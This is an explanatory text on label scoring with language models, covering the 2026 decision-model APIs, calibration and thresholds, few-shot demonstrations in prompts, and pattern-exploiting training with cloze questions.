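In the autumn of 2026, several companies turned label scoring into a product. TypeSafe, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released Jev on 15 September. OpenAI released its Decisions API in public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. On 11 November, Google announced its own service, which uses a model called Gemini Decision. Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare also released decision models that autumn.

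A program sends such a service its questions and a state, which is the text or data to judge, and gets back probabilities instead of text. OpenAI's version has three question types, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A predicate estimates the probability that a condition is true, a choice selects from the caller's options, and a score rates the input on ordered levels. For a restaurant review, a program could use a predicate to check whether the review mentions the price, a choice to sort it into "positive", "negative" or "unclear", and a score to rate the service. Willison (2026) notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that Jev has the same three types. When Willison submitted a photo of pelicans to OpenAI's model and asked whether it contained any mammals, the model returned a probability of 0.0.

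The model processes the state once for many questions and answers each without access to the other answers. OpenAI permits 400 questions per request, and Google permits 1,000, according to *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026). Jev charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI charges 10 cents, and neither charges for output. OpenAI says in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) that its service runs GPT-6 Luna up to ten times as fast as its ordinary interface does.

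Jev can't return a category that the caller didn't list, but it can assign a high probability to the wrong one. The claim in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev "can't hallucinate" is therefore true only of the form of the answer.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data. The methods of several open imitations are public, and Tang and Zheng describe what each of them scores:

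| Open model | Underlying model | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| SemIf-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, without further training | The letters of the options |
| JevLite | Qwen3-4B, with further training | The tokens of the permitted labels |
| Laya | ModernBERT-large | The model's internal vector at a mask marker next to each option |
| Open-Jev | DeBERTa-v3-large | The average internal vector over an option's name and definition |

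The first two are left-to-right models with ordinary label scoring. The others use masked models, as Schick and Schütze did, but with options the caller can change with each request. SemIf-4B needed no training, so the interface doesn't require a new kind of model. The demonstration website *NOT JEV* runs this sort of scoring in a browser. On 102 public test questions from TypeSafe, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights scored 40.7% and one with 4 billion scored 84.5%, compared with a published 88.3% for Jev.

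### What 28 early papers found

Tang and Zheng audited 28 papers about decision models that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026. They found no independent accuracy advantage for these models over comparable label scoring. Most of the papers couldn't have shown one, because 21 of the 27 that evaluated a model compared it with generated answers or with no other model, rather than with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model.

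The closest comparison comes from Ren and colleagues' work on detecting scam calls. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write its answer, and then read the probabilities of its label tokens. They trained another copy as a decision model. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scam call receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decision model reached 0.972 and the ordinary model 0.950. Even a combination of three decision models, which reached 0.974, was not significantly better than the ordinary model. Yu and Yao built a dedicated output layer for decisions about images and compared it with the model's ordinary one, using the same training data. Both reached an accuracy of 0.761.

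Jev is also less accurate than strong language models on difficult tasks. It was 14.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. In social-science annotation, its macro-F1 was a median of 11.6 points below that of the best of 19 language models for each task. Many of the reported ties come from tests that were so easy that they couldn't distinguish the models. In one, Jev and several language models answered all 20 scientific questions correctly on every repetition. Tang and Zheng suggest that Jev may do worse on hard tasks because it can't write out intermediate steps.

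The gains in speed and cost are much clearer. Most studies measured 0.15 to 0.45 seconds per request, and several reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of leading models. In the judging comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Jev took 0.15 seconds instead of 1.89 and cost 0.36% as much.

Some of this advantage comes from how the service runs rather than from the model. When Yu and Yao processed an image once and then asked 32 questions about it, each question took about a ninth as long as in separate runs. Any label-scoring system could reuse its processing in this way. In a study of network management, storing the answers to repeated requests cut the median difference in response time between Jev and a language model to less than a millisecond.

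All this evidence comes from the first nine days after Jev's release and covers essentially one version. The audit predates the services from OpenAI and Google.

### Probabilities that match how often the answers are right

The makers of Jev and Gemini Decision both advertise calibrated probabilities. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the formal definition for a yes-or-no question:

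P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

Here p̂ is the model's probability and Y is 1 if the correct answer is "yes". Of the emails to which a calibrated model gives a spam probability of 0.7, about 70% are spam. The papers on bias corrections also use the word "calibration", but in a different sense. Those corrections are meant to improve the choice of label, and can leave the probabilities far too high.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A program sorts the answers into bins by their probability, takes the difference between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

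ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − probability_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have an average probability of 0.95 and 57 of them are right, which is 95%. The other 40 have an average probability of 0.65, but only 18 are right, or 45%. The first bin has no error and the second has one of 0.20, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If 10% of reviews mention the price, a model that returns 0.1 for every review has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate the reviews that mention the price from those that don't. Errors can also cancel out when results are pooled. In one study in the audit, Jev's ECE was 0.047 when several benchmarks for detecting misbehaviour by AI models were pooled, but the median ECE of the individual benchmarks was 0.168.

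In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it returned a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it returned 0.6 to 0.7. A program that accepted every answer above 0.6 would have let through many wrong ones.

Temperature scaling can reduce such errors. It raises every probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With a T of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A program chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. With 50 labels, Islam cut the calibration error by a third. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models on the 20 categories of banking questions. The bias corrections lowered the average error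 from 0.251 to 0.223, and a temperature lowered it to 0.088.

The user's own labels are necessary because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Molas points out that Jev returns the same probability for the same message to two companies, even if one receives far more spam than the other. Suppose a score of 0.7 is correct at a company where half of all messages are spam. At a second company only 5% are spam, but the spam and the genuine messages look just like those at the first. The odds that this message is spam are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, at the first company. Multiplying them by 0.05/0.95 gives the odds at the second, 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%. No model can return both 0.7 and 0.11 for the same input, so a model's maker can promise calibrated probabilities only for data like its own.

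### Why 0.5 is often the wrong threshold

A program needs a threshold to act on a probability. Decision services commonly use 0.5 for yes-or-no questions, but *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a case where that fails. If a model assigns 0.40 to every faulty conversation and 0.10 to every faultless one, a threshold of 0.5 finds no faults, while 0.30 separates the two groups perfectly.

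Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If p is the probability of a fault, flagging a conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed fault. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

The threshold should be 0.5 only if a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

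When the probabilities aren't calibrated, the threshold has to come from labelled examples. Saha compared six decision models on 100 apartment-leasing assistant conversations that people had checked for errors. Only three of the models had a threshold at which both precision and recall reached 80%. Saha recommends choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Testing on the same examples used to choose the threshold would make the result look better than it is. With only 100 conversations, the best threshold could also shift noticeably if another hundred were added.

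Many systems use a threshold to decide when to pass a case to a stronger model or a person. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, a system accepted Jev's confident judgements and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. It scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 57% as much. But passing cases to a second model only helps if that model corrects the first model's mistakes. In another study, language models repeated Jev's mistake in 96% of their verdicts on the cases where Jev had been most confidently wrong.

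## Adding worked examples to the prompt

A prompt can contain finished examples of a task as well as its description. Each demonstration pairs an input with its correct output. The new input comes last, in the same format, with the output missing. For restaurant reviews, the whole prompt could look like this:

> Decide whether the reviewer was satisfied with the restaurant overall. Answer "positive", "negative" or "unclear".
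>
> Review: The soup was cold and nobody apologised.
> Label: negative
>
> Review: Loud room, slow service, and the best ramen in town. Go.
> Label: positive
>
> Review: It's on the second floor, opposite the station.
> Label: unclear
>
> Review: Great pasta, but we waited an hour and won't be back.
> Label:

With label scoring, the program picks the label y with the highest

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

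where x₁ to x_k are the example reviews, y₁ to y_k their labels, and x the new review. The demonstrations affect the result only as any earlier text does. They make a single lower-case word a likely continuation, and the third one gives the model an idea of what "unclear" covers.

Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same. The model keeps nothing from the reviews afterwards, so the program has to include them in every request. Brown and colleagues suggested that models acquire this ability during ordinary training, because a single document sometimes repeats the same small task several times.

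### What demonstrations did for GPT-3

GPT-2 had been far from usable without training on the specific task. In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested whether larger models would make better use of worked examples in the prompt. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens, and called the largest GPT-3. The models could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for 10 to 100 examples, depending on the task. For most tasks, the team drew the examples at random from the task's training data, drawing again for each test item.

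The table shows GPT-3's results with zero, one, and many demonstrations. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores.

| Task | None | One | Many | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
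| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC) | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 92.0 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

GPT-2 had answered 4.1% of the factual questions correctly, so 29.9% was a large improvement, but systems that searched documents still did much better. The gain from demonstrations varied just as widely. It was 18 BLEU points for French-to-English translation and almost nothing for school science questions.

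Demonstrations can improve accuracy even on a task the model can already do, such as LAMBADA, which involves predicting the missing last word of a sentence. Without an indication that the word ends the sentence, a language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote the passages as cloze questions, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ___. → Bob". GPT-3 did worse with one example in this format than with none, but more examples raised its accuracy by 10 points. The longer prompts lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20 points. On most other tasks, the benefit of demonstrations also grew with model size.

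GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, with 32 worked examples per task in the prompt. The larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's training data, had averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system had averaged 89.0.

GPT-3 stayed near chance on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. In one of the eight tests, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4% right, where guessing gives 50%, and none of the other wordings that Brown and colleagues tried worked well. On ANLI, a natural language inference dataset built to be hard for models, the seven smaller models scored about 33%, the same as guessing among three answers. GPT-3 did clearly better than that only in the last of the dataset's three rounds. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be that GPT-3 reads only from left to right,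 because these tasks require looking back from one text to the other. That can't be a fundamental obstacle, since the chat models of 2026 also work from left to right and routinely compare texts when instructed to.

### Which examples to choose

Choosing a prompt's examples at random is risky because accuracy can depend on which ones are chosen. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five random sets of labelled film-review sentences. Four of the sets led to accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth to 86.9%.

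Liu and colleagues replaced the random draw with a search for similar examples:

1. An encoder, a model such as RoBERTa that condenses a text into a list of numbers, processes every labelled example in advance.
2. When a new input arrives, the encoder processes it too, and a program finds the k examples whose numbers are closest.
3. The program puts these examples and their answers into the prompt, ahead of the new input.

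As a first check, they answered 100 factual questions with the ten nearest examples and then with the ten farthest. GPT-3 got 46% right with the nearest and 31% with the farthest. The full tests compared nearest with random examples:

| Task | Demonstrations | Random | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Describing a table in a sentence, BLEU | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 |
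| Natural Questions, % correct | 64 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions, % correct | 64 | 41.0 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA, % correct | 10 | 59.2 | 62.4 |

Some of the gain on factual questions comes from retrieved examples that contain the answer. One test question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on. The retrieved examples included nearly the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 correctly answered "The Persian gardens", whereas with random examples it had answered "Shalimar gardens".

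In other cases the neighbours only showed what kind of answer was wanted. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 first named the Library of Congress. When the prompt included examples such as "Where did the name jack russell come from?", with the answer "Reverend John Russell", it named Melvil Dewey. Copying the answer of the nearest question would have been right only 24% of the time on Natural Questions, so for most questions GPT-3 still had to come up with the right answer itself.

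The film reviews are an exception. Liu and colleagues also tried an encoder already trained on labelled film reviews. With that encoder, a simple vote among the nearest examples reached 92.5%. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, reached 93.4% with the same examples, less than a point higher.

The method also needs a lot of labelled data. The pool for Natural Questions held 79,000 questions, and accuracy rose steadily as Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000. Each prompt contains only a handful of examples, but someone has to label the whole pool they are chosen from. A developer who has only twelve labelled reviews has little to choose from, and with thousands it would be possible to train a classifier instead.

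### Order and class balance

Changing the order of the same examples can give very different results. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four film-review sentences, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, and others about 50%, which is chance. With its best order, the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights exceeded 90%, which is comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences.

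No order of the examples worked well in general. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller one. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of 0.05, so a developer could not have used one ranking to predict the other. No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, worked reliably either. On film reviews, accuracy varied less with order for larger models, but these models remained sensitive to order on some other tasks.

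Most of the bad orders pushed the model towards one label for nearly every input. Bias correction raised average accuracy considerably but left large differences between orders.

Lu and colleagues used the lopsided answers to find better orders without further labels. They had the model continue the prompt with new texts of its own and threw away the labels it gave them. For each order of the demonstrations, the model then classified these texts, and a program computed the entropy of the results:

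H = −Σ p_v × log p_v

where p_v is the share of texts that receive label v. Suppose one order labels 95 of 100 texts positive and another labels 55 positive. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.20 and 0.69, so the program prefers the second. For the largest GPT-2, this raised accuracy on film reviews from an average of 66.8% to 81.8%. Across eleven tasks and all model sizes, the improvement was 13% in relative terms. But the method rewards an even spread of labels, so like batch correction it is a poor fit for very unequal classes.

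Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that order hardly mattered. On Natural Questions, five orders of the nearest examples gave scores between 41.6% and 42.8%. The type of task probably explains the disagreement. In sentiment classification, the same two labels recur throughout the prompt, and the model can start repeating one of them. The answers to 64 factual questions are nearly all different, so there is no label to repeat. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of changing the selection of examples with the effect of changing their order, and concludes that order is significant and that universally good orders are hard to find.

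The balance of classes matters for the same reason as order, since the demonstrations also suggest how common each label is. But a balanced prompt doesn't guarantee balanced answers. When Lu and colleagues tried film-review prompts with two examples of each class in all 24 orders, the model still strongly favoured one label in most of the orders that failed.

### How many demonstrations

Brown and colleagues found that more demonstrations were usually better, but not always. When they had separate labelled data, they used it to choose the number. Later studies differ on where the gains end. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, saw little improvement beyond eight demonstrations on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Liu and colleagues still saw gains on Natural Questions as the number rose from 5 to 64. Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations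 raised accuracy but did little to reduce the model's sensitivity to their order.

Min and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A few examples are enough to show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. Only the connection between inputs and labels takes many examples to convey, and the models in their experiments made little use of it. Each additional factual question, however, can add a new fact or a closer match.

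GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens restricted how many demonstrations a prompt could include. Current models accept far longer prompts, so developers can include hundreds or thousands, a method called many-shot prompting. Cost then becomes the main constraint. If each demonstration has 100 tokens, 500 of them add 50,000 tokens to every request. OpenAI's decision service charges ten cents per million tokens, so the demonstrations would add half a cent per text, or $500 for 100,000 texts. With that many labelled examples, a developer could instead train a small classifier once and send it only the new text.

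### Do the labels have to be right?

Min and colleagues found that giving worked examples the wrong labels, such as "positive" for "The soup was cold and nobody apologised", makes surprisingly little difference. They tested six language models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They count these as twelve models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method scores each label after the input, as in the prompt above. The channel method puts the label first and scores how likely the input is to follow it.

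Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with labels that were either all correct or all drawn at random from the permitted ones. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. In most cases, the models still did clearly better than with no demonstrations.

Changing other parts of the demonstrations did more damage:

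| Change | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | 0 to 5 |
| Sentences from an unrelated source instead of typical inputs | 3 to 16 in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words instead of the permitted labels, direct method | 5 to 16 |
| The same, channel method | 0 to 2 |

Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the type of input and the format. On this account, the models can already tell a good review from a bad one and don't learn to do so from the prompt.

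With two classes, a random label is correct half the time, so about eight of the 16 demonstrations still had the right label. Min and colleagues therefore tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a GPT-2 further trained on many tasks presented through demonstrations, kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations on classification. GPT-J, an ordinary language model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% on classification compared with correct labels, but still did better than without demonstrations. So at least some models use the pairing of inputs and labels.

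There is also a floor effect. With the direct method, three of the models did no better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets even when the labels were correct, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much there. Because of the cost, Min and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only six of the 26 datasets.

The bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. Sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and question answering are all common in ordinary text, and labels like "positive" already have a meaning. GPT-3's results were very different when it had to remove symbols inserted into a word, for example to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It answered 8.3% correctly with only a description of the task and 67.2% with 100 demonstrations. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt, since the task is artificial and unlikely to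 occur in the training text. They did not claim this for every task, and placed translation at the other end of a scale, as something the model must have learned in training and only has to recognise.

A probabilistic view is consistent with both results. Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with a probability for each possible task and each demonstration updates those probabilities. Suppose that a model initially treats ordinary sentiment labels as 99 times as likely as reversed ones, and that each reversed label is three times as probable if the task is in fact reversed. After four such demonstrations, the odds are 81 to 99, and the probability of the reversed task is 45%. After five it is 71%. With random labels, the right and wrong ones roughly cancel out, leaving the initial probabilities, which favor the correct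 task when it is familiar. For an unfamiliar task, the initial probabilities are not useful, so the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations.

The calculation also predicts that 16 wrong labels in a row should reverse the model's answers almost completely. The answers of MetaICL and GPT-J changed far less than that, so these models gave the labels much less weight than the theory suggests.

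Correct labels on the examples matter most when a category's meaning differs from everyday usage, as "budget" does in RVL-CDIP. An example can show this difference only if its label is right. Mishra and colleagues found that even a written definition often fails to override the usual meaning.

### Demonstrations for models that can already do the task

Demonstrations can also include intermediate steps, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem along with its answer. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting, and for years it was a standard way to test models on mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined whether it still helps. They tested open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, on 1,319 primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and 5,000 problems from school competitions (MATH). In every prompt, they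 instructed the model to reason step by step and to mark its final answer with a LaTeX box command.

On the word problems, prompts without examples scored higher than all the others once Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to extract the boxed answer. Eight worked examples had seemed to help before that because the script took the last number in the reply as the answer, which often failed when the model had followed the instruction to box its result. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, so models that imitated them produced replies the script could score correctly.

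They then tried seven ways of choosing examples, including random choice, similarity, and a preference for solutions with many steps. For the stronger models, nearly all of these scored no higher than the instruction alone, and the few gains on the word problems were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by more capable models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better than the traditional ones but only occasionally beat the prompt without examples. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually did not change the results much.

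Worked examples still helped weaker and older models. The 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and the first Qwen, and the smallest Llama 3.2, all improved significantly, even after the correction to the script. This agrees with the earlier research, which used similar models.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models largely ignore the examples, but judging by their error counts, the examples changed many answers without improving accuracy overall. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 183 word problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of the problems were wrong both times. The result covers only mathematics, and the main tests used ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1, which work through long solutions unprompted and would seem to have even less to gain from examples.

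*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 AG's News articles into the dataset's four topics, varying the number of demonstrations from 0 to 8. The table shows macro-F1.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
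| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best number of demonstrations was 0 for two of the models, 2 for another two and 8 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B did much better with one demonstration than with none, but with eight it did almost as poorly as with none. Llama 3.3 70B was among the best classifiers in the study without demonstrations, but not after it was given one. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance with 200 articles.

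These curves don't isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations. Dwivedi and Soni arranged the demonstrations by class, took them from one fixed pool and used a single selection for each number. With one, two or three demonstrations, at least one of the four topics never appeared. Each step in the table therefore changed the number of demonstrations, the topics they covered and the topic that came last, and any of these could have caused the drops. The study also used only one dataset, on which fine-tuned BERT models exceed 94% accuracy, and it tested models that are small or well behind the best of 2026. Still, it refutes the rule of thumb that three to five demonstrations are a safe choice.

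The scores for Llama 3.3 70B were far lower at first. The program that read the replies found no valid label in 19.5% of them when the prompt had no demonstrations, and in 76% when it had five. A revised program cut the 76% to 2%, and the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.79. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the failures to wordy replies that put the label at the end of a sentence.

The code they print doesn't support this explanation. The old program looked for a label anywhere in the reply, so it would have found "World" in the sentence they quote as a typical failure. That sentence is also longer than their 20-token limit on replies, so the model would have stopped before reaching the label. What went wrong remains unclear, and the corrected scores for this model may be unreliable.

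Both studies nearly reported a scoring fault as an effect of the examples. Examples change the form of a reply as well as its content, so a developer who compares prompts with and without them should record how many replies the program couldn't parse. Label scoring avoids this problem because there is no reply to parse.

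## Training on a few labelled examples through a cloze question

A developer can use labelled examples to adjust the model's weights instead of putting the examples in every prompt. Pattern-exploiting training (PET) does this with cloze questions.

### How PET works

Suppose a developer has ten labelled Yelp reviews, a few thousand unlabelled ones, and the four Yelp patterns. PET has three steps:

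1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the language model for each pattern on the ten labelled reviews.
2. Let all these models together label the unlabelled reviews.
3. Train one ordinary classifier on the result.

In the first step, a program turns each labelled review into a cloze question and adjusts the model to make the correct label word more likely. Training reduces a number called the loss, here the cross-entropy L_CE, which for one review is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.85, the loss is 0.16 for a positive review and 1.90 for a negative one.

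Training on so few examples can overwrite much of what the model learned from ordinary text, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Schick and Schütze therefore had the model keep practising its original task, restoring masked words, on the unlabelled reviews. With L_MLM as the loss for this task, the total loss is

L = (1 − α) × L_CE + α × L_MLM

with α = 0.0001. The weight is so small because L_MLM is typically much larger than L_CE. The extra practice helped a great deal with ten labelled examples. With more it mattered less and sometimes lowered accuracy, except on natural language inference, where it always helped.

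Results also vary from run to run, so Schick and Schütze trained three models per pattern, which makes twelve for Yelp. In the second step, the program averages their raw scores for each class l:

s(l | x) = Σ w(p) × s_p(l | x) / Σ w(p)

The weight w(p) is the accuracy of pattern p on the labelled examples before any training. For example, two patterns might have weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The first gives "great" a score of 3.0 and "terrible" 1.0, and the second gives them 1.0 and 1.5. The weighted averages are 2.33 and 1.17. Softmax would turn these into probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24, but PET first divides them by a temperature of 2, which gives 0.64 and 0.36. PET uses both probabilities as the review's soft label, which records how close the decision was. Giving every pattern the same weight worked about as well as weighting by accuracy.

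The classifier in the third step has the same kind of new output layer that failed with ten examples. It now has thousands of examples to learn from, although models labelled them. Once it is trained, the developer can delete the other twelve models.

This procedure removes the need to find the best pattern. The table shows accuracy with ten labelled examples.

| | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
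|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single pattern, after training | 39.6 | 82.1 | 50.2 | 36.4 |
| Best single pattern, after training | 52.4 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| All models together | 51.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 40.6 |
| Final classifier | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |

### Several generations of models

In PET, the models for different patterns can't learn from each other, and a bad pattern adds wrong labels to the final training set. Schick and Schütze's iterative version, iPET, trains several generations of models before the final step. For each model, a randomly chosen quarter of the other models labels unlabelled texts. The program adds some of these texts to the model's training set, preferring those with high scores and keeping the class proportions the same. A new model for the same pattern then trains on the larger set.

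Each generation has five times as many examples as the one before, and the process stops once there are at least 1,000. Ten labelled examples grow to 50, 250 and 1,250. On Yelp, two reviews per star rating grow to 10, 50 and 250 per rating. Starting with 100 examples takes only two more generations, with 500 and 2,500 examples.

Growing the labelled set slowly matters because the early models make many mistakes. When Schick and Schütze skipped two generations and had early models label a large set at once, the results were clearly worse.

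The same method can start without labels. The first ten training examples then come from the texts that models not yet trained on the task score highest for each class.

### What ten, a hundred and a thousand examples bring

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
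| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | iPET | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |
| 100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 100 | iPET | 62.9 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With ten examples, PET gets 87.5% of the news stories right. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks as labels accumulate, and with a thousand the two methods tie on AG's News. The advantage lasts longest on natural language inference, where PET is still 12 points ahead with a thousand examples. But ten labels don't help there, as iPET reaches 53.6% with none and only 43.2% with ten.

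Some of the gain could come from the unlabelled text, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. Schick and Schütze tested this on Yelp by training RoBERTa further on unlabelled reviews before fine-tuning it. This improved ordinary fine-tuning, but it remained clearly worse than PET. They also compared PET with UDA and MixText, two methods that learn from unlabelled text by paraphrasing it through machine translation. With ten labelled Yahoo questions and a smaller RoBERTa, UDA reached 36.7%, MixText 20.6% and PET 59.0%, even though they had picked the best test-set results for UDA and MixText.

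PET can also help when there is far more training data. One dataset contains comments in German, French and Italian, labelled by whether they support or oppose a political proposal. With 1,000 German examples, PET raised macro-F1 on German comments from 43.3 to 66.4. With all 45,640 German and French examples, it still raised the score from 77.6 to 78.8. It also improved results for Italian, for which there was no training data.

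### Thirty-two examples against GPT-3

Brown and colleagues released GPT-3 a few months after PET. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 demonstrations per task. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze used PET and iPET to train ALBERT, a masked model with 223 million weights, on 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. PET averaged 74.0 on the test sets and iPET 75.4, although GPT-3 is 785 times as large as ALBERT.

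PET's lead over GPT-3 is small compared with the effect of changing the training examples. On three of the tasks, PET averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 with three random sets of 32 examples, while GPT-3 averaged 65.4. The choice of model mattered even more. Replacing ALBERT with RoBERTa lowered PET's average by 8 points, and using GPT-2 instead of ALBERT lowered it by 20.

Schick and Schütze also compared training on the examples with putting them in the prompt, using the same model for both. They chose XLNet because 32 examples are too long for ALBERT's input. On CB, a small inference dataset, XLNet scored 88.7% when trained on the examples through PET and 56.3% with the examples in its prompt. On RTE, another inference dataset, it scored 60.4% and 49.5% respectively. Compared with the GPT-3 results, this is stronger evidence that a small model gains more from training on a few examples than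 from having them in its prompt.

Unlabelled text was less important than it had seemed. On three tasks, the trained models together averaged 68.0 without it, while the final classifier, which used it, averaged 66.6. For these tasks, the unlabelled text mainly served to replace many models with one.

### Training without unlabelled text

Two later methods used no unlabelled text. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) introduced one of them, LM-BFF, in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They trained RoBERTa with a single pattern on 16 examples per class and used another 16 per class to choose the settings. Across 15 tasks, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 11 points.

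They also measured how much the label words matter once the model trains on examples. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences, using the pattern "It was ___." and 32 training examples.

| Word for positive | Word for negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7 |
| good | bad | 92.5 |
| cat | dog | 91.5 |
| dog | cat | 86.2 |
| terrible | great | 83.2 |
| none (new output layer) | none | 81.4 |

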